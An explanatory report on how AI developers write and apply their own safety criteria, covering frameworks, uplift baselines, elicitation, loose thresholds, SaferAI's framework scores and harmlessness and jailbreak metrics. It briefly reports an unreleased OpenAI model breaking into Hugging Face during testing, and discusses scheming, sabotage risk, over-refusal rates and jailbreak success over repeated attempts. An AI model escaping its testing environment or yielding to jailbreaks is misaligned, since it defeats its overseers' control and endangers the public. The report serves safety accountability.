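# How loosely defined safety criteria let AI developers grade their own systems favorably

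## How AI developers judge the safety of their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models also decide whether those models are safe enough to use and sell. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors each write the conditions a model has to meet, run most of the tests and announce the result. Outside organisations do some of the testing, and laws in California and the European Union now cover part of the process, but the developers still decide most of the details.

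Developers rely mainly on three terms. Harmlessness is a model's tendency to avoid harmful answers and actions. A dangerous capability is one that could help cause severe harm, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Adequate mitigation means safeguards, such as filters or protection against theft, that reduce a model's risk to an acceptable level. Developers can't test for any of these directly, so they have to choose a test, a measure and a cut-off to represent each term, and two competent developers can choose very differently.

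### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what point it acts, and how. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the practice as setting risk thresholds beforehand, committing to specific mitigations at each threshold, and being ready to pause if the mitigations aren't in place. Making these decisions before training a model makes it harder for a developer to justify skipping the precautions afterwards.

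METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, the first version of which is dated December 18, 2023, in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

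The frameworks are similar, but they don't share an agreed scale. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. All twelve include some safeguards on released models and some form of oversight, but METR found that only seven address how to bring out a model's full ability during testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, noted that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking capabilities to it, and that many of the measures are voluntary. Anthropic (2026) still describes its own policy as voluntary.

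A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and conclusions. System cards are slightly older than frameworks; OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card covers one model around the time of its release, so it does not establish how much risk the developer's activities pose as a whole.

Anthropic introduced risk reports to fill that gap. It wrote a pilot in 2025 and published the first regular report in February 2026, under the third version of its policy, with a new one due every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff can use, and assesses the safeguards as well as the models. It gives its verdicts in words, rating the risk of sabotage by an AI model "very low but not negligible" and the risk of models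 helping well-resourced groups make novel chemical or biological weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty". GovAI welcomed the added transparency but observed that the reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

### Uplift, baseline, elicitation and residual risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with help than without it. The tester chooses what "without" means, and that choice is called the baseline. Suppose someone who has never baked is making a wedding cake with an expert on the phone. Without the expert, the beginner might have no instructions, a shelf of cookbooks or the whole internet. The expert looks far more useful when compared with no instructions than with the whole internet.

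The choice of baseline also affects how much a model appears to help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets the baseline for biological and chemical threats as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A company that instead compared its model with last year's chatbots could report much less uplift from the same experiment. In its risk report, Anthropic tries to give both the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

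Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Without enough of it, a test can underestimate what the model can do. Language models often do better when testers prompt them to reason step by step, or let them try a question several times and keep the best answer. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and said it was now tracking such gaps.

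Elicitation errors mostly make a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. In principle, OpenAI allows for this by treating the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do after release, because users will keep finding better techniques.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A car with good brakes and seat belts can still kill someone, but we let people drive it because we accept the remaining risk. When a developer calls a powerful model safe to release, it is usually claiming that safeguards such as filters and monitoring make a terrible outcome unlikely enough, even though the model may be quite capable of helping to cause one.

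### Who writes, tests, reviews and decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The group approves threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and recommends safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments ahead of the Paris AI summit that the committee can also delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns.

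The first version of the framework also set up a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, along with OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps implement it, and a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team reviewed the pilot risk report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside review of risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

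Both companies have some people whose job is to object. For large training runs, OpenAI has begun to develop safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an aspiration and concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as the ones in those industries. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the accompanying internal checks. A second employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can then each veto the run.

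Developers' safety checks could catch many problems, but most of the people who carry them out work for the company whose model is under review, and they apply criteria that their colleagues wrote.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI's model Astra, which the company assessed in the summer of 2026, is a convenient case because OpenAI published its view at more than one stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. The developer makes choices throughout, starting before the model exists.

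The developer first chooses how to word the criterion. OpenAI has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if, given the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This description is fairly concrete for a safety criterion, but testers must still decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "well-protected."

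Developers can't lawfully test a model by having it attack a country's banks and power stations, so they test something related, such as whether it can attack practice targets inside a sealed network. OpenAI calls these measures proxies. The choice of targets, the tools the model gets and the number of attempts can each change the score.

OpenAI sets levels of performance in advance that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. A low score can help OpenAI conclude that the model is below the threshold. A high score doesn't establish that the model is above it, but leads to further work, such as attacks by human experts, consultations and more expensive outside evaluations. This is reasonable, because a model can do well on practice targets and still fail against real ones, but it also means that a reassuring result can settle the question sooner than a worrying one. However,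 OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold simply because it couldn't rule this out.

The fourth choice is how to interpret the results. OpenAI describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, including how far to trust the tests. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet it, making it the first OpenAI model to do so.

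This self-assessment was expensive for OpenAI. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused work on Astra and that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost. The article also describes a less flattering case, in which another unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

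A developer can still release a model that exceeds the threshold if it adds safeguards and judges that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the standard in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer also decides how much is sufficient. OpenAI says it then records why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail.

Finally, the developer decides what to publish. Anthropic (2025) removed text from the pilot risk report that would have increased the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text that it judged had too little public benefit to publish. The internal reviewers and METR saw the full version and commented on the cuts, but other readers could not check the removed text themselves.

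### Uncertainty or tilt

Anthropic's early warning threshold is loose enough that informed people can apply it in good faith to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

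Loose criteria could make safety verdicts imprecise or biased, depending on how developers resolve doubtful points. If they are sometimes strict and sometimes lenient, the errors will tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but readers should have less confidence in any single verdict of "low risk", because the true risk could be higher or lower. If developers usually resolve doubtful points in their own favor, the true risk is probably higher than the verdict, and readers should correct for that.

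It isn't obvious whether developers tilt their safety judgments in their own favor. They do sometimes reach verdicts against their own interests. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in its August risk report, and disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Developers could still favor themselves overall, since a company can be strict when the evidence is clear and generous when it is doubtful. Testing for this means examining the doubtful cases and how much room the wording of each criterion left the developer in deciding them.

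## Ways a safety criterion can be loose

A loose criterion, like Anthropic's early warning threshold, lets informed people reach opposite verdicts in good faith from the same evidence. If two reviewers disagree because one of them hasn't seen the test results, or wants to please the company, the wording isn't the cause. Similarly, under the UK government's guidance on frontier AI safety, developers should define thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them (quoted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, by Pistillo of the AI safety group Apollo Research, 2025).

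A safety criterion can be loose in the way that "drive at a reasonable speed" is looser than "drive no faster than 50 km/h". Nearly everyone would agree that 200 km/h through a village is unreasonable, and even a vague safety criterion is easy to apply to a model that can barely follow simple instructions. The wording starts to matter when a model is close to the threshold, which is also when a developer most needs the criterion.

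### Where the looseness comes from

Many criteria depend on a word of degree. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Suppose everyone agrees that a model would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. One reviewer could call the increase significant because the chance has doubled, while another could call it insignificant because it adds only one chance in 10,000. Pistillo relays the same complaint about the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework.

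A criterion can also omit the baseline for comparison or use one that changes over time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones. Widely available models improve every year, so the same ability can count as dangerous one year and ordinary the next. In Anthropic's policy, a footnote on novel biological and chemical weapons suggests a fixed baseline, a world that has only "the best AI models as of 2023". For weapons that already exist, the criterion is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but the policy doesn't specify what help they would otherwise have.

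Some safety criteria don't make clear whom the safeguards have to stop. xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, wrote in its August framework that its security was good enough to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". A bored student and a professional ransomware gang both fit that description, and security that stops the student may not slow down the gang. Anthropic is more specific about the well-resourced teams it worries about, giving the example of a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities. This gives reviewers a common example to assess, though they can still disagree about what such a team could do.

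Other criteria describe a terrible outcome without giving the probability at which it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm partly as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell what chance of it the company would accept. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or provided for assigning probabilities to anything. They were writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, so they aren't neutral, but anyone can check this claim against the frameworks.

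A developer can also put off writing the requirement. In October 2024, Anthropic was still "working on defining any further Capability Thresholds" that would require its next level of safeguards. In August 2025, xAI wrote that it planned "to add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks", and it repeated the sentence in December. Until the developer writes the requirement, nobody can show that a model has failed it.

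Finally, the criterion may be clear but the response optional. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important actions, including pausing development. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, if running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" that system. Two people could agree that a system met this condition and still disagree about whether xAI had to do anything.

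### Leniency, judgment and deception

A safety criterion can be lenient without being loosely defined. xAI's August 2025 framework required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK before release. MASK is a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Two testers who ran it in the same way would probably get similar rates and reach the same verdict, but a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% would pass.

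If a criterion is lenient but specific, the public can at least see the leniency in advance. Anyone who reads "less than 1 out of 2" can object before xAI tests a model. If xAI had instead required an "acceptable" level of honesty, readers would have had to wait for the result to learn how lenient the criterion was, and even then they might not have found out.

The same framework set a stricter limit for restricted questions about biology and chemistry, requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20. xAI developed the question set for internal use with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but didn't specify whether testers should ask the questions plainly or try to trick the model into answering. A model could pass when asked plainly but fail when testers try to trick it.

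A criterion can also rely on experts without being loose. Two radiologists may disagree about a scan, but if they follow the same written rules, a hospital can measure how often they disagree and improve the rules. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes something similar, with graders using seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators to award marks from A to F. In one version, the graders would then discuss their reasons in a workshop and could change their marks. The paper acknowledges that the marks might still be inconsistent, because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively.

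Anthropic's policy leaves more to the judgment of the people in charge. It lists what a risk report must cover, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate. They may judge well, but the policy has no rule for weighing the evidence, so two other experts could reach a different answer.

Deliberate deception is a separate problem. A developer that knows its model failed a test but reports a pass is deceiving the public, however exact the criterion. If the criterion is loose, a developer does not need to lie to announce a favorable verdict, because it can sincerely believe the verdict even when a competent critic sincerely thinks it is wrong. Loose wording in a framework is therefore not evidence that the developer acted in bad faith.

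### xAI's figure of one hundred deaths

Some criteria are loose even though they contain a number. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it focused on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of a large-scale attack. The attack had to involve weapons of mass destruction or the hacking of critical infrastructure, and it had to cause either more than one hundred deaths or damage worth over $1 billion. Its draft that February used the same figures (xAI, 2025).

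The figures set how bad the outcome has to be but not how likely. Suppose two xAI engineers agree that allowing a certain kind of request would create a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills more than one hundred people. The first engineer considers an attack that kills just over one hundred, which averages about 0.001 deaths a year and seems trivial. The second points out that a pandemic killing ten million people would also count as "more than one hundred deaths". At the same odds, that averages 100 deaths a year, which doesn't seem trivial. Even if they agreed on which attack to consider, "non-trivial" doesn't specify how large the risk has to be.

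Stelling and colleagues give an example of a more complete limit: less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. It states a severity, a probability and a period, so two engineers who agree on the odds of that much damage must also agree on whether a system meets the limit. They could still disagree about the odds, since there is no long record of AI-assisted attacks to calculate them from. Applying the limit therefore still takes judgment, but the judgment goes into an estimate that other people can examine and challenge.

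The figure had two other limitations. xAI used it to help decide which requests needed extra safeguards, but based its conditions for releasing a model on the answer rate and dishonesty rate described above. The figure also covered only misuse by people, and xAI had no equivalent for a model that escapes its developer's control.

In December 2025, xAI (2025) adopted the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law. The definition covers serious injuries as well as deaths, lowers the threshold to more than 50 victims in a single incident, and keeps the $1 billion figure for property damage. It applies to a "foreseeable and material risk", but "material" is no easier to measure than "non-trivial", so a legal definition can be as loose as a company's own.

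The newest version, from June 2026, has neither the casualty figure nor the numerical cut-offs for releasing a model. Instead, xAI (2026) promises to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and to proceed only if the risks "remain within acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". The promise to estimate probabilities partly answers the complaint by Collman and colleagues, but xAI still doesn't state which probabilities it would accept.

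Developers, lawmakers and researchers don't agree on how many victims make a catastrophe. xAI started at 100 deaths, California uses 50 deaths or serious injuries, and OpenAI refers to thousands. Alaga and colleagues use 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. Two developers could therefore both report a low risk of catastrophe but mean events of very different sizes.

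### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management, conducted the broadest measurement of these gaps. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

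Each score runs from 0%, for a framework that doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, for one that meets the highest possible standard. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". For every score, the researchers published supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a developer would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best-scoring practice among its peers on every criterion. Most developers could therefore improve a lot without developing new practices.

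A quarter of the overall score depends on governance, including whether a company has a dedicated risk officer and an internal audit team. A company could have both and still write vague criteria, so the score isn't a measure of looseness. Three narrower results are more relevant: whether the developer defines how much risk it accepts, whether it sets measurable thresholds for risk, and whether it sets measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse.

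| Developer | Overall score | Defines acceptable risk | Measurable risk thresholds | Measurable safeguard thresholds (misuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 25% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 25% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 10% | 0% |
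| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

No developer reached 25% for defining acceptable risk, and eight of the twelve got 7% or less. Meta did best, mainly because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. All twelve scored zero on expressing acceptable risk as severity multiplied by probability, and on explaining why they might accept more risk than other industries do.

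Eight developers scored 10% or less for measurable risk thresholds. OpenAI earned some credit for its threshold on AI self-improvement, which refers to making a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Scores for safeguards against misuse were even lower, with no developer above 10%. The researchers looked for rules such as a maximum success rate of 1% for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Scores for protection against theft were slightly better. Google DeepMind scored 50% for measurable security thresholds because it used a scale of security levels from RAND, a research organization, while Anthropic scored 10% and the others zero.

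Some of this looseness may be hard to avoid. A framework that copied every best practice would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The researchers suggest that AI companies could adopt governance practices from older industries, whereas good methods for setting and measuring acceptable AI risk may not exist yet. Google DeepMind could be more exact about security because RAND had already defined the levels on the scale it used, which fits this explanation.

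The study scores companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short framework can score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. A company can also ignore what it wrote. The researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its evaluation results. The study also doesn't measure how lenient the criteria are, so a developer could score well for a precise capability threshold that is much too high to catch a dangerous model.

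Scoring also required judgment. Two researchers each produced the first scores for part of the criteria, and two more reviewed all of them, but the line between a "partially" and a "moderately" addressed criterion isn't sharp. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions seems close to a measurable safeguard threshold, yet xAI scored zero on that criterion, perhaps because it asks for a safeguard threshold linked to each risk threshold and xAI's limit isn't linked to one. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which finished third. The researchers published their reasoning, so readers can check scores that seem too generous or too harsh.

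Several of the scored frameworks are now out of date. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) has since updated its framework announcement to introduce version 3.1, which adds levels for spotting less extreme risks earlier, and xAI has rewritten its framework. The scores apply to the 2025 frameworks and may be too low or too high for the newer versions.

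### The case for flexible wording

Developers have a good reason not to make every criterion exact, because a criterion written too early can measure the wrong thing. METR (2025) noted in March that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other developers. One of the benchmarks in xAI's 2025 frameworks, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. A developer could easily check whether a model exceeds a set score on such a test, but a model that chooses the right answers could still be a poor guide to laboratory work. Everyone who applied an exact cut-off would then reach the same wrong conclusion about the model's risk.

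Exact criteria can also go out of date quickly. When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. Pistillo observes that OpenAI's later models raised concerns that the framework didn't cover, such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Describing the dangers of 2023 more precisely wouldn't have helped with this.

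Anthropic makes this argument in its current policy. It says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead. It acknowledges that, as a result, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time. Microsoft (2026) similarly describes its framework as a set of processes that can incorporate better evaluations as they mature.

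Precise promises have another disadvantage if the company can't keep them. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. But a flexible document gives readers less to hold a company to. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would normally pay closer attention to the exact text of such a policy, but that this one's "fundamental design principle" was flexibility.

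How much loose wording matters depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between helping a company learn to manage risk and letting outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording suits a company that is still learning, but it is hard for regulators to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove when the company only promised to act "as appropriate". The fine may even discourage developers from making detailed commitments, since those are easier to break.

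The argument for flexibility is much stronger for tests than for goals. Developers can't know which benchmarks will be useful in two years, but they can still state whom they want to stop, what they are comparing the model with, and what chance of a catastrophe they would accept. Collman and colleagues ask for a process that produces probability estimates, but they don't ask developers to write every probability into the framework, since the estimates should change as evidence comes in. They cite NASA as an organization that often publishes both its estimated odds of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. NASA has decades of launches to learn from, so an AI developer's first estimates would be much rougher, and the developer would have to publish how uncertain they were.

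## What counts as harmless

Developers routinely report a harmlessness score, usually a percentage close to 100, though they rarely quantify the risk they accept. Readers can interpret the score only if they know how the developer built the test.

### From an ideal to written rules

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They described a harmless assistant as one that avoids offensive or discriminatory answers, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. They acknowledged that people and cultures disagree about what is harmful, and that whoever deploys an assistant has to take responsibility for the definition.

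Developers have since turned the ideal into written rules. Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and its constitution describes the values it wants the models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Rules like these make harmlessness easier to test, because a grader can compare an answer with a rule. But in practice, "harmless" then means that a model follows its own developer's rules, which differ from one developer to another.

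Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against the model, using 24 files of code with known security flaws. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic didn't count these answers as failures because its policy permits them. A developer with a stricter policy could have counted the same answers as harmful.

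### How developers make a harmlessness score

Testers start by choosing categories of harm. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 16 policy areas, including illegal substances and targeted violence. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from illegal substances. If Anthropic had left out that category, the two scores would have been much closer.

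The testers then write or collect the requests. A request can be blunt or disguised as fiction or research, and the same model will usually score lower on disguised ones. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from people it had asked to attack the model. OpenAI has also used a standard set of prompts alongside a harder "challenge" set, according to its evaluations page. Anthropic had separate higher-difficulty sets for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that reported only the standard set would publish a better score.

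The length of the exchange can matter even more. In a single-turn test, the model answers one message, while in a multi-turn test, a simulated user tries to steer it toward harm over a whole conversation. An older Claude model plays the user, following a brief from Anthropic's policy experts that sets out the user's persona, aims and tactics. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 percentage points) of conversations. On child safety, the figures were 99.90% and 84%. A conversation gives the model more chances to fail, and one bad reply is enough to fail the whole conversation. However, Anthropic grades each set of conversations against a rubric specific to that set, so the extra turns may not explain the whole drop.

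Testers also choose which version of the product to test. The figures above are for the model as other companies' software reaches it, through Anthropic's API and without a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message). On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the system prompt includes safety instructions. With them, the harmless response rate for single messages rises from 94.67% to 99.53%, which means the model fails more than eleven times as often without them. Neither figure includes the effect of the extra filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies in actual use, which should prevent some of the remaining failures.

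For single messages, Anthropic calls a response harmless if it doesn't facilitate the harm the user requested. In a new test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens on social media, Anthropic treats even partial help as harmful. If it counted only complete help as a failure, the same conversations would get a higher score.

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers have AI models do much of the grading. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz worried that most of the card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude. A grader that shares the tested model's blind spots could miss the same harms.

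Changing the grader can also change a model's score even if its behavior stays the same. *Section 8*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94% on conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Opus 4.6. *Section 8* attributes the improvement to updated graders, which checked, for example, whether the model referred the user to crisis services. If that explanation is right, readers can't tell how much of the 30-point rise came from better answers.

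Finally, the developer averages the results, which can hide a serious weakness. A model that gets 100% in 15 equally weighted categories and 52% in the sixteenth averages 97%. Developers often publish a margin of error with the average, such as the ±0.73 points Anthropic gives for Fable 5.1's single-message score. This margin covers chance variation in the results but not the effect of choosing other categories, prompts or grading rules, which can be much larger.

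### Why the published figures don't form a ranking

The measures below differ in what they test and what they count as a failure. The newest models in the table date from September 2026, before the upgrade described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Developer and model | Measure | What counts as a failure | Requests and format | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
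| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmless response rate | The response helps with the requested harm | Single messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages | 94.67% (API), 99.53% (claude.ai) |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Over-refusal rate | The model refuses an acceptable request | Single messages in the same areas and languages | 0% (API), 0.34% (claude.ai) |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Appropriate response rate, suicide and self-harm | Any inappropriate response in the conversation | Conversations with a simulated user | 60% (API), 94% (claude.ai) |
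| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Refusal rate, cyber jailbreaks | The model doesn't refuse a forbidden request | OpenAI's own jailbreak tests | 91.5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate, coding | An attack succeeds | Repeated attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 63.0% after 100 |

The table's scores of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 91.5% for Astra measure different things, so they don't show which model is safer. A model that resists 91.5% of jailbreaks might resist nearly all plain requests. OpenAI's figure also covers only cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic's is an average over 16 areas. The figures for Opus 4.5 are attack success rates, so higher is worse.

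Comparisons within one test are more useful. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59% of requests on the same jailbreak tests. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement on those tests. But even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic warns that its results for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it routinely updates the tests.

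Other developers have used different measures. In 2025, Google reported the safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a change from the previous model, so readers could tell whether the new model was safer but not how often it failed. Meta reported a violation rate and a false refusal rate for Llama 3 in 2024, a pair of measures similar to Anthropic's. xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions covered only biology and chemistry.

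Incomplete reporting makes the results of AI tests in general harder to compare. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of which are not specific to safety. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or model settings. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

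In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a standard summary of OLMo 2, an openly available model, from the published reports on it. They found a safety score of 80.6 but no statement of the metric behind it, so a reader can't tell whether the score is a percentage or, if it is, of what. For Qwen3-4B-Base, another open model, they had no safety results to enter.

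### A small failure rate over many attempts

A person who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, the chance that it withstands 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. An attacker needs only 69 attempts to have an even chance of success. In general, if the failure rate is *p* and the person makes *n* attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

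The developer could call this model 99% safe, a critic could reply that it usually fails when someone persists, and both would be right, because they are describing the same behavior over different numbers of attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same 1% chance of success whatever happened before. Real attempts often aren't. At one extreme, a model might always give a harmful answer to one request in every hundred and never to the others. The chance of getting a harmful answer to a randomly chosen request would then stay at 1% even after 100 attempts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal could raise that chance above 63%.

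VentureBeat compared how Anthropic and OpenAI test their models and reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 63.0% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been about 99%. It was lower presumably because some attacks never worked on some tasks, however often the testers tried. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the danger, but a reader who saw only the single-attempt rate would have underestimated it far more. VentureBeat found no published 100-attempt rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 or its earlier reasoning models, so the comparison can't show which company's models better resist a persistent attacker.

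The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the harm. Someone in distress may ask a chatbot for advice once and act on the answer, so the single-attempt rate is informative. A criminal can keep trying for hours, so the chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts matters more. Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate depends partly on how well they withstand people trying to cause one, but repeated attempts also matter for everyday fraud and harassment.

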